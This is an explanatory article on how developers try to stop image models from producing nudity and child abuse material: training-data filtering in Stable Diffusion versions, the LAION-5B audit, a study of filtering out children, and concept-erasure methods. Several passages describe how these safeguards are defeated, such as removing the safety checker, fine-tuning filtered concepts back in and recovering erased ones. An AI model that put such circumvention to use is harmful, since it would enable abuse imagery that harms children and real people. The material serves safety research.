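The filter reduced nudity. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate images. Many of the prompts don't explicitly ask for nudity. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 of version 1.4's pictures and 417 of version 2.0's, a fall of 48%. That is a large reduction for users who don't want such pictures, but version 2.0 can still produce them.

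In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a fast.ai forum thread from the week of the release, one user assumed that the new model was inherently safe for work. Another, who ran a Twitter bot, found it trivial to get NSFW images from it. This user noticed that Hugging Face's software ran version 2.0 without a safety checker by default, and borrowed the one from version 1.5. The old checker was still useful after the training data had been filtered, at least for someone publishing images automatically.

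### Two weeks later, a looser filter

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December 2022. The company said it had made the filter less aggressive in response to user feedback, which reduced false positives while still removing adult content. It also reported that the new version rendered anatomy and hands better.

The new threshold was 0.98. Stability AI trained the finished 2.0 model for 55,000 more steps at the old threshold of 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98, according to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a copy of the documentation for 2.1. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* reports that the smaller version of 2.1 got 220,000 steps at 0.98.

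"Less aggressive" understates the change. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.98 treats losing one harmless image as equal to keeping 49 unsafe ones. The filter now removed only images that the detector rated as almost certainly unsafe, so an image scored at 0.9 went into the training data. Stability AI's statement that the filter still stripped out adult content is true of the most obvious pornography, but it can't be true of all adult content unless the detector scored nearly all sexual images above 0.98.

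The repair also took only about a ninth as many training steps as the base model, 155,000 at the new threshold compared with 1.4 million. This supports OpenAI's view that adding something to a model later is easier than removing it. It was still a lot of training by a hobbyist's standards, because Stability AI was improving pictures of people in general.

### Which changes came from the filter?

Users missed other things besides nudity. Many had been adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, to their prompts to get more impressive pictures, but the name no longer had much effect in version 2.0. Pictures of celebrities were worse too, and old prompts gave unfamiliar results. Users suspected that Stability AI had removed artists from the training data to avoid lawsuits.

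Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied it. "There has been no specific filtering of artists here," he told The Verge (*Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder*, 2022). He didn't answer when the reporter asked whether legal worries had motivated the changes.

Mostaque blamed the text encoder. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* shows that the company had filtered the images and, at the same time, replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an encoder that LAION had trained on public data. OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, but The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Mostaque said it contained "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's didn't.

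This explanation is plausible. If "Greg Rutkowski" appeared in very few of the encoder's training captions, the encoder may give the name much the same embedding as any other rare name. The denoiser, which receives the prompt only as embeddings, then couldn't connect the name to a style, even if it had trained on dozens of Rutkowski's paintings.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* says instead that Stability AI deleted famous modern artists' names from the image labels but kept their art. Users would see the same result either way, but this contradicts Mostaque's account, and the article's only evidence is the model's behaviour. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, follows Mostaque's account and attributes the loss of nudity to the data and the loss of artists and celebrities to the encoder.

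Version 2.1 partly separates the filter's effects from the encoder's, because it kept the new encoder but loosened the filter. The encoder therefore can't have been the sole cause of any problem that 2.1 reduced. Stability AI reported improvements in people and anatomy, which fits its explanation that the filter had removed too many images of people. But it also reported that 2.1 was much better at art styles and pop culture and brought back many of the old prompts. So the filter may have caused some of the damage that Mostaque attributed to the encoder, perhaps because a lot of fantasy art and celebrity photography shows skin. However, 2.1 also had more training, and Stability AI supported its claims with sample pictures rather than measurements.

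The drop in nude images from 796 to 417 has the same problem. The two models had different encoders as well as different training data, so we can't confidently attribute the whole drop to the filter. Gandikota and colleagues point out that retraining is so expensive that it is hard to link a particular change in the data to a particular change in the model. OpenAI's two copies of GLIDE provided a much better test of filtering.

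The distinction matters for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which depends on likeness as well as nudity. Stability AI set out to remove only nudity. If Mostaque was right, changing the encoder also accidentally made celebrities harder to imitate.

### Who should decide what an open model learns?

Mostaque defended the filter as protection against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual content might combine them, and the developer of an open model can't watch for people who try to make it do so. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw," he wrote on Discord. Children appear in so many ordinary pictures that removing them would have done more damage than removing the sexual content. Researchers have since tested whether a model can combine subjects that it has only seen separately.

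Some users called the filtering censorship. One wrote on Reddit that the choice to make NSFW content "should be in the hands of the end user" and that a limited model went against the spirit of open source. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community that makes sexual images with Stable Diffusion, compared the model to an artist's brush, which isn't blocked from drawing anything. The group was planning to raise money for its own unrestricted models.

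Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune the missing content back in, comparing the model to a pizza base to which people can add the toppings they like. He also said that none of his critics had given a comprehensible reason to publish a model that included both children and sexual content.

His first reply deals with the complaint about freedom, but it weakens the case for the filter, since somebody who wants to make abuse images can fine-tune too. The filter can still be worth having, because the developer doesn't give the ability to everybody who downloads the model, and anyone who wants it has to seek it out. Version 1 weakens the case more. As one user reassured the others, the new release didn't affect the earlier versions, which people could keep using without any fine-tuning.

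The users' argument works best for adults who make pictures of imaginary adults. The person running the model can't consent for a child, or for a real woman whose face is in the picture. But the filter was a blunt way to protect those people, because it also took away lawful nudity and much ordinary anatomy from everyone else.

A commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge explained that a closed service such as Midjourney can block prompts, so it can train on nudity and benefit from what the model learns about bodies. An open developer has to filter the training data instead, which hurts picture quality more. The commenter also doubted that fine-tuning was a realistic answer, because only companies could afford to do it at scale. That was too pessimistic about small additions, which are cheap to make with LoRA, but the doubt is more reasonable when it comes to retraining a model's overall ability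 to draw anatomy.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Stability AI had a similar argument with its users after it published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 12 June 2024. The company had promised realistic hands and faces in *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*. Users instead got mangled hands and upside-down bodies, and pictures of women lying on grass became a running joke. Some hoped that fine-tuning by the community would fix the model, according to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024).

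Many blamed safety measures for Stable Diffusion 3's trouble with anatomy. Justin Maier, the head of Civitai, wrote that the trouble came from Stability AI protecting itself from liability. He had earlier said the same of SDXL, the 2023 version, and argued that leaving genitals out of the training data could also make a model worse at drawing fingers. Maier knew these models well, but his site also depended on users who wanted adult content. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reported the theory but could not confirm it, and Stability AI didn't respond to 404 Media's questions.

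Stability AI's research paper on Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), states that the company used NSFW detectors to remove sexually explicit images before training. The company's *License Update*, from July 2024, acknowledges "critical quality issues", mainly with body poses and words that had been too rare in the training set.

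Stability AI didn't say why those poses were rare. It is reasonable to suspect that the filter removed them, since the company had admitted that this happened with version 2.0, but it is still conjecture. The choice of sources or the wording of captions could also leave a dataset short of people lying down, and a fault in a later stage of training could also distort bodies. Some users got better anatomy by listing NSFW terms as things the picture should not contain, which is odd if the model had learned nothing about such content, but this evidence is too anecdotal to settle the cause.

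In July, the company promised a much improved version within weeks. It instead released Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October, saying it had taken time to develop the model further rather than make a quick fix, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases next-gen open-source Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024). The announcement included an anatomically correct picture of a woman lying on grass, which PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) interpreted as a joke at the company's own expense.

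## Can a model still produce what was filtered out of its training data?

Emad Mostaque defended filtering Stable Diffusion 2's training data by arguing that a model can't mix children with sexual content if it has learned about only one of them. Such a filter can fail in three ways. The detector may miss some of the images it should remove. The model may combine two subjects that the developer allowed, such as children and adult nudity, into one that the developer wanted to prevent. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune a missing subject back in.

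### What the filters missed in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of links to images on the web. Before publishing the list, LAION tried to remove illegal images using CLIP and a set of keywords. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked how well this had worked.

David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies online harms. US law doesn't let most researchers view child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to confirm what it is, so his team never looked at the images. Thiel described the method in an interview with Hendrix (*Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, 2023). The team took the links that LAION's detector had scored as most likely to be NSFW and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre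 for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. The team then looked for images whose embeddings were close to those of the confirmed images and sent them through PhotoDNA too. It also used a classifier to look for abuse images not yet in any database, and compared the dataset with a list of exact fingerprints from the US clearing house.

The audit found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). That is a tiny share of 5.85 billion, but Thiel considered it a significant undercount. About 30% of the links his team checked were already dead, and some of those images may have been online when developers trained on them. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team had found. He also thought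 LAION could have caught every known image by working with a child safety organisation from the start.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared its images and links with more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones.

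LAION calls its figure of 2,236 links an upper bound, because many of them are probably dead, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. But the bound covers only material its partners knew about by July 2024. LAION also matched exact fingerprints, which change if anyone resizes or recompresses a picture, so it could have missed altered copies of known images. Thiel's guess included images that no organisation had catalogued, so the two figures could both be correct.

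If LAION had removed only the entries for abuse images, anyone could have found those images by comparing the cleaned list with the old one. LAION therefore deleted tens of millions of other entries at the same time. One version drops about 65 million entries that had both a very high NSFW score and suspicious words in the caption. A stricter version drops 176 million, about 3% of the original, to remove most sexual content.

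The vast majority of the 2,236 matches had an NSFW score above 0.99. Stability AI's threshold of 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 would have removed nearly all of them, and even the looser 0.98 for version 2.1 would have removed most. The developers of the first version trained on a broad sample of LAION-5B that included the images with high scores. A filter that removes known images may still miss unknown ones. Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools for detecting child abuse images, warns in *Safety by Design* (2025) that general NSFW filters may miss signs specific to such images. LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough on their own and recommended that other dataset builders also use fingerprint lists.

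Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and his report advised hosts to stop distributing any that lacked safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway removed the original 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time Re-LAION was released.

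### Combining permitted subjects

Even removing every abuse image from LAION-5B would not have solved the problem. According to Thiel's report, those images probably had some influence on what Stable Diffusion can produce, especially where the same victim appeared repeatedly, but the model could also combine what it had learned about children with what it had learned about sex.

Image models are useful largely because they can combine things they learned separately, which researchers call compositional generalisation. A model that has seen many zebras and many bicycles can draw a zebra on a bicycle, even if no such picture was in its training data. A developer who wants to prevent a combination therefore has to remove at least one of its parts from the training data.

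Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human turned this into advice for developers. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) asks those who train open models to make "best efforts" to keep images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Developers can comply by removing either the images of children or the adult sexual content. Nine companies, including Stability AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI, committed to the wider set of principles in April 2024, according to Thorn (2024).

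The advice was plausible, but no one had tested whether removing children from the training data would work. The one encouraging precedent was a version of GLIDE that OpenAI had trained on data without any people. OpenAI's researchers couldn't get it to produce a person with any prompt they tried, but few users would want a general image generator with that limitation.

### A test with children wearing glasses

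Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on data without children can still generate images of a child wearing glasses. The glasses were a harmless stand-in for sexual content, because the researchers could not legally or ethically generate abuse images. They presented the study, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

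They framed the test as a game, a common way of defining security in cryptography. An attacker wants a certain kind of picture. If the attacker has the weights, they may first alter the model. They then choose a prompt and the random noise from which the picture starts, the model produces one picture, and a judge decides whether it is what the attacker wanted. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

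$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Creţu and colleagues report Q, the smallest number of attempts that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. For example, a Q of 12 means that between 22% and 24% of single attempts succeed.

A defence works if the whole effort takes too long to be worthwhile:

$$t_1+t_2\,Q\ \ge\ t_{\max}$$

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and judge one picture, and t_max is how long the defence should last. If t₂ is ten seconds and the attacker leaves the model unaltered, a Q of 12 delays them by two minutes. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example of t_max. To hold out that long, the model could produce the filtered content only about once in 63 million attempts. With open weights, the developer also needs t₁ to be very large, ideally comparable to the time needed to train a model from scratch.

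The first obstacle to filtering out pictures of children was detecting them. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detection methods, including keyword lists, age estimators and models that answer questions about a picture. They defined a child as anyone under 18 and included drawings, sculptures and partial views, since an image generator can learn from those too. On 10,000 hand-labelled pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures with children but also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without any.

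They used this detector to filter all of CC3M (about 2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34 million pictures containing faces). On LAION-Face, it found only 87.3% of the children. A better combination found 92.4%, but would have taken over 30 years to process the dataset one picture at a time.

For each dataset, they then trained one model on all the pictures and one on the filtered set. The models used Stable Diffusion 1's design and were otherwise as alike as possible, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than the one between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. As is usual, they trained only the denoiser from scratch and used a pretrained text encoder and autoencoder, so the text encoder had already learned words for children from unfiltered data.

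People recruited online judged the pictures. An attempt counted as a success if the judge was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses, which is a lenient standard.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of children left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed (Q), prompts written by hand | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed (Q), prompts improved by software | 9 | 7 |
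| Extra attempts compared with the unfiltered model, after fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model after fine-tuning | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Filtering made images of children harder to generate, but an attacker still needed no more than 12 attempts. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) puts the increase at up to about ten attempts. Images of children still made up roughly 0.6% of the filtered CC3M and 2% of the filtered LAION-Face, which was evidently enough for the models to learn to generate them.

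The filter had a larger effect on apparent age. The people judges accepted as children looked about 15 on average with the filter, compared with 7 or 8 without it. A count of attempts does not show this difference. Creţu and colleagues argue that a filter should aim to make a model useless to offenders, since it may be impossible to guarantee that no picture qualifies as abuse material. Although a 15-year-old is still a child, a change in apparent age could matter by that standard.

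### What fine-tuning restored

Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children. This took 16 minutes on one graphics card and removed nearly all of the difficulty that filtering had added. The filtered LAION-Face model then needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and the CC3M model needed one more. The children still looked about three years older after adjusting for the quality and style of the pictures.

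Creţu and colleagues also tested whether a filtered model could learn to reproduce a particular child's likeness. They used a few public photographs of each of three child actors, who had become famous too recently for the models to have learned their likenesses already. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones. The test was small, with five judges from the research team and ten pictures per model for each child, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. But it found no evidence that filtering protects a real child whose photographs are online. The researchers promised to delete the models on publication, and wrote that they had come to doubt whether posting a photograph publicly amounts to consent for such research.

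A better detector would not necessarily have helped. Researchers imitated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cartoon cat from the Pokémon games that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, it produced Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They repeated the experiment with a scrambled name, in case "gatito", Spanish for kitten, had helped the model, and it succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

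This is good evidence that someone can add a completely absent subject to a model and combine it with things the model already knows. It is less conclusive about children as a class, because Sprigatito is a single character with a fixed appearance and the model already knew about cats and cartoons. A model that had never seen a child would have to learn much more variety, although it could build on what it knows about how adults look.

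Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. "None" is a little too strong, since the age gap didn't close entirely and some people won't fine-tune the model. But the conclusion is fair for anyone willing to spend an hour on fine-tuning. By contrast, when hazardous biology was filtered out of language models' training data, the gap lasted through thousands of steps of further training.

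Closed models benefit more from filtering, because their users usually can't fine-tune on whatever they like and the operator can watch for repeated attempts. Creţu and colleagues caution that a determined person may spread the attempts over several accounts. They didn't test filtering together with other safeguards.

### From glasses to the real case

The findings about detectors apply directly, because a developer who wants to filter images of children out of training data needs the same detectors whatever the reason. The fine-tuning result probably applies too, because it depends mainly on how easily a model can learn what children look like, which has little to do with glasses.

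The figure of 12 attempts is less likely to carry over, and the real combination could take more attempts than the harmless one, for two reasons. First, glasses are a small addition to a face, whereas sexual content involves the whole body. The test pictures all contained faces, many showed no body, and any bodies were clothed. Second, children who wear glasses are common, so some of the pictures that the detector missed probably showed them, and the models may have learned the combination partly from those examples.

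Other differences suggest that filtering would be less effective in practice than in the experiment. Commercial models learn from billions of pictures, so the same detector would leave millions of pictures of children in the data. In this study, the model trained on the larger dataset, LAION-Face, needed fewer attempts than the one trained on CC3M, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Offenders are more patient than ordinary users and already break the law. Some fine-tune models on real abuse images, which the experiment deliberately did not imitate, and a model trained this way depends less on combining separate concepts.

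The experiment removed children from the training data and kept the equivalent of nudity, whereas Stability AI kept children and removed much of the nudity for Stable Diffusion 2. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define and so harder to detect. The argument about fine-tuning applies to either choice, since ordinary pictures of children and pictures of naked adults are both easy to find. A developer could remove both, which would force an attacker to restore both, but nobody has measured how much protection this would add.

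Creating child sexual abuse images is illegal in the UK even for a safety test, so most developers have had to rely on indirect methods. Thorn recommends testing separately whether a model can draw adult sexual content and whether it can draw realistic children. If it does both well and is good at combining subjects, it can probably produce the illegal combination. Better evidence may come from measures the UK government introduced in November 2025, which would let it authorise a few organisations to test models directly under strict conditions, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI adds that checks on a base model can't fully prevent misuse after release, particularly when people run open weights on their own computers.

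### What legitimate users lose

Removing children from the training data makes a model less useful to people who have good reasons to ask for a picture of a child, such as teachers, illustrators of children's books and parents who want a birthday card.

The filter also removes many pictures without children. It discarded 27% of CC3M, although only about 7% of the pictures show a child, so roughly three quarters of what it discarded was a mistake. A standard measure of overall picture quality hardly changed, but the filtered models did worse on particular subjects. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had contained children. Both filtered models drew older women when asked for a mother, and the LAION-Face model more often made women look like paintings instead of photographs.

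Creţu and colleagues tried a detector that flags images less readily. It fixed two of these problems on LAION-Face but created new ones on CC3M, where the model became worse at drawing playgrounds. They expect larger datasets to make playgrounds easier to draw again, because more pictures of them would survive the filter. But more data won't correct a skewed selection. If the filter removes most young mothers because they are holding babies, the remaining mothers will still tend to be older in a larger dataset.

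These drawbacks support Mostaque's decision to remove sexual content rather than children, which is also one way to follow Thorn's advice. Fine-tuning can undo either choice. Thorn acknowledges that excessive cleaning can reduce a model's abilities, and claims only that separating sexual content from images of children makes abuse "more difficult". The experiment supports that claim for people who don't alter the model.

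It's hard to tell how many developers have followed the advice. Thorn's 2025 progress report says more companies need a strategy for preventing harmful combinations, but it relies partly on the companies' own reports. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support child safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well those work.

### Underage figures that nobody asked for

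Separating the two kinds of content may do more to prevent accidents than to prevent deliberate abuse. *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, a study from the 2026 WACV computer vision conference, tested six prominent image models by prompting them for pictures of adults and estimating the ages of the people shown with software. All six sometimes produced people who appeared to be underage. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so most often. Someone using such a model to make lawful pictures of naked adults could accidentally produce an illegal image.

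Age-estimation software makes mistakes, especially with people close to 18, so human judges might have accepted some of these figures as adults. A youthful face in an ordinary portrait is harmless. The legal danger arises only when the model can also draw sexual content, so a model without that ability is much less likely to produce an illegal picture by accident. Removing children from the training data would probably help too, since the people drawn by Creţu and colleagues' filtered models looked older, but it would be a greater loss to everyone else.

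## How is a concept erased from a trained image model?

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 from scratch on filtered data, but the model could still generate nudity. Another training run would be expensive, and retraining on filtered data often makes images worse, as Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) note in *M-ErasureBench*.

Concept erasure modifies a model after it has been trained. Gandikota and colleagues published an erasure method in March 2023, and they counted the nude images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 to test it. The method needs only the name of a concept and 1,000 short training steps, without any pictures.

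Erasure also suits open models because the edit is in the downloaded weights and, unlike the safety checker, isn't a separate part that users can delete. Gandikota and colleagues thought this made the weights "safe to distribute", though other researchers have since recovered erased concepts in several ways.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most erasure methods reuse a technique that diffusion models already rely on to follow prompts. An older technique used a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, to push each picture towards the requested category. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, did without the classifier. During training, their software randomly blanks some of the captions, so one network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. To make a picture, the software runs the denoiser both ways at every step and exaggerates the difference:

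$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Here z_t is the noisy latent, c is the embedded prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and α is the guidance scale. The bracket gives the direction in which the prompt changes the noise prediction. With α = 1, the software uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A higher α moves the prediction further in the same direction, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. Researchers often test Stable Diffusion at α = 7.5.

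A real prediction has thousands of components, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the denoiser predicts (0.2, 0.5) without the prompt and (0.6, 0.3) with it. The difference is (0.4, −0.2), and a guidance scale of 7.5 gives (0.2, 0.5) + 7.5 × (0.4, −0.2) = (3.2, −1.0).

The same arithmetic can steer a picture away from a concept, by subtracting the concept's direction instead of adding it.

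### Safe Latent Diffusion: steering during sampling

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski's team posted in November 2022 and presented at a conference in 2023, subtracts that direction while the picture forms. The denoiser makes three predictions at each step: one for the user's prompt p, one for an empty prompt, and one for a text S that describes unwanted content. The software combines them as

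$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)-\gamma\right]$$

$$\gamma=\mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The first formula is ordinary guidance, except that it subtracts a correction γ that points towards the unwanted content. The scale μ has a separate value for each component of the prediction. It is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the unwanted text's prediction by at least a threshold λ, so the correction doesn't change those components. A higher λ changes more of the picture.

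The team's default S was a list of 20 terms, including violence, nudity and drug use. The team offered four strengths of correction. All but the strongest begin only after several steps, to preserve the picture's overall composition. The weak setting could leave nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting might replace nudity with a bikini, and the stronger ones with something closer to a dress.

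To test SLD, the team built I2P, the benchmark of real user prompts that Gandikota and colleagues later used to count nude images. Only 1.5% of the prompts had toxic wording, so a list of banned words would have caught few of them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced inappropriate pictures 39% of the time, and SLD at full strength cut this to 9%. The classifiers also flagged about 9% of harmless pictures, so many of the pictures still flagged with SLD may have been false alarms.

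A separate experiment used prompts for a picture of a body from each of 50 countries. Explicit nudity appeared in over 75% of the pictures for Japan and 35% on average across all the countries. The prompts requested nothing sexual, and the nudity was a result of the training data. SLD reduced the figures to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average.

SLD leaves the model's weights unchanged. The correction is code in the sampling loop, so anyone who runs the model can switch it off, like the safety checker. SLD also requires a model that has learned what to avoid, so Schramowski's team advised against removing all inappropriate images from the training data. That advice would suit a company that runs the sampling code itself, but it leaves everyone who downloads an open model able to generate such images. However, the team found that SLD worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers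 had filtered the training data.

### Erased Stable Diffusion: training the model to steer away

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method by Gandikota and colleagues, uses negative guidance to produce training targets. After training, the model steers away from the concept even when the sampling code doesn't apply negative guidance.

The aim is to make an image x less likely the more clearly it shows the concept c:

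$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The original weights are θ*, the edited weights are θ, and η sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c) / P(x). Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, and the denoiser's noise predictions can stand in for the gradients of those logarithms. This gives the training target:

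$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\text{old}}(\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(c)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(\varnothing)\right]$$

Each ε is a prediction of the noise in the same partly denoised image at the same step. The left side is the edited model's prediction when the prompt names the concept c. The right side contains two predictions from a frozen copy of the original model, one prompted with the concept and one with an empty prompt, ∅. The arrow means training moves the left side towards the right side.

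In each training step, the edited model draws part of a picture of the concept. The frozen model then predicts the noise with and without the concept's name, and the software combines the two predictions into a target. The software then adjusts the edited model's weights to reduce the squared distance between that model's prediction and the target.

With the numbers from the guidance example and η = 1, the target is (0.2, 0.5) − (0.4, −0.2) = (−0.2, 0.7). The edited model starts as a copy of the original, so it first predicts (0.6, 0.3), and the squared error is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. If one update moves the prediction a fifth of the way to the target, it becomes (0.44, 0.38) and the squared error falls to about 0.51.

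If training reaches the target and leaves the empty-prompt prediction unchanged, prompting for the concept at a guidance scale of 7.5 gives (0.2, 0.5) + 7.5 × (−0.4, 0.2) = (−2.8, 2.0). The original model gave (3.2, −1.0). Ordinary guidance now pushes the picture away from the concept, and a higher scale pushes it further.

The effect of erasure also depends on which weights are trained. The ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model. It is suited to erasing an artist's style, which the developer wants to remove only when a prompt names the artist. ESD-u changes the remaining layers, so it affects images regardless of the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention nudity.

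On the I2P prompts, ESD-u cut the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced more than three times as many, despite its expensive training on filtered data. In a study with 13 participants, ESD-x removed artists' styles more thoroughly than SLD or an ordinary negative prompt.

In early results, erasing a concept also damaged images of other things. With η at 1, 3 and 10, ESD removed 83%, 88% and 92% of nudity, while a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%. Some erasures were also superficial. A model meant to have forgotten churches often just drew them without crosses. *CRCE* (2025) attributes part of the problem to ESD's training target, arguing that it does not account for concepts related or unrelated to the erased one.

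### Unified Concept Editing: solving for new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which requires no training and instead directly edits two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One matrix turns each piece of the prompt into a key, which helps determine where in the picture that piece has an effect. The other turns each piece into a value, which determines what it contributes there.

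UCE starts with a list E of concepts to erase and a list P of concepts to protect. For each matrix, it looks for new weights W that minimise

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

where c_i is the embedding of a concept to erase and c_i* is the embedding of its replacement. The first sum makes the layer respond to the erased name as it used to respond to the replacement. For an artist, the replacement might be the word "art", and for nudity it is an empty prompt. The second sum protects the layer's original response to every concept on the list P. Neither sum protects a concept that appears on neither list.

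This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}W_{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^T+\sum_{P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^T+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings cover every direction in the embedding space, which takes at least 768 embeddings in the first Stable Diffusion. Adding a third term, λ‖W − W_old‖², which penalises any change to the matrix, removes this requirement. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that this term also helps preserve other concepts.

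An example with invented numbers shows how an edit can damage something nobody meant to change. The matrix is a single row, (4, 2), and the embeddings are (1, 0) for "gun", (0, 1) for "tree" and (0.8, 0.6) for "camera". The original responses are 4 for gun, 2 for tree and 4.4 for camera. A developer wants to lower the response to "gun" to 1 and keep the response to "tree" unchanged. Changing the row to (1, 2) does both, but it also cuts the response to "camera" from 4.4 to 2.0.

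Adding "camera" to the protected list means that two weights must now fit three targets. The least-squares compromise is about (1.96, 2.72). "Camera" recovers only to 3.2, "gun" is 1.96 instead of 1, and "tree" rises to 2.72. Real matrices have many more weights, but related concepts have similar embeddings, so a developer can face the same trade-off.

UCE is fast. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed several methods for erasing parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE took 1.4 seconds, while ESD took almost three and a half hours.

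The original experiments also tested how many artists UCE could erase at once while protecting the rest of a list of 1,000. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower score means a closer match. The unedited model scored 14.5. The score rose only to 15.1 after 100 artists were erased, but after 500 it was 72.4, and pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

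*MACE* (2024) erases many concepts at once. It trains a separate LoRA to remove each concept, then uses a closed-form edit to merge the LoRAs into one set of weights. In one demonstration, it removed Bill Clinton's likeness and a painter's style from the same model. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE can handle up to 100 concepts, but training a LoRA for each takes a lot of computation, and the method doesn't work on models that generate pictures as a sequence of tokens. Kim and Qi describe a later method, EMCID, that makes more than 1,000 edits at once.

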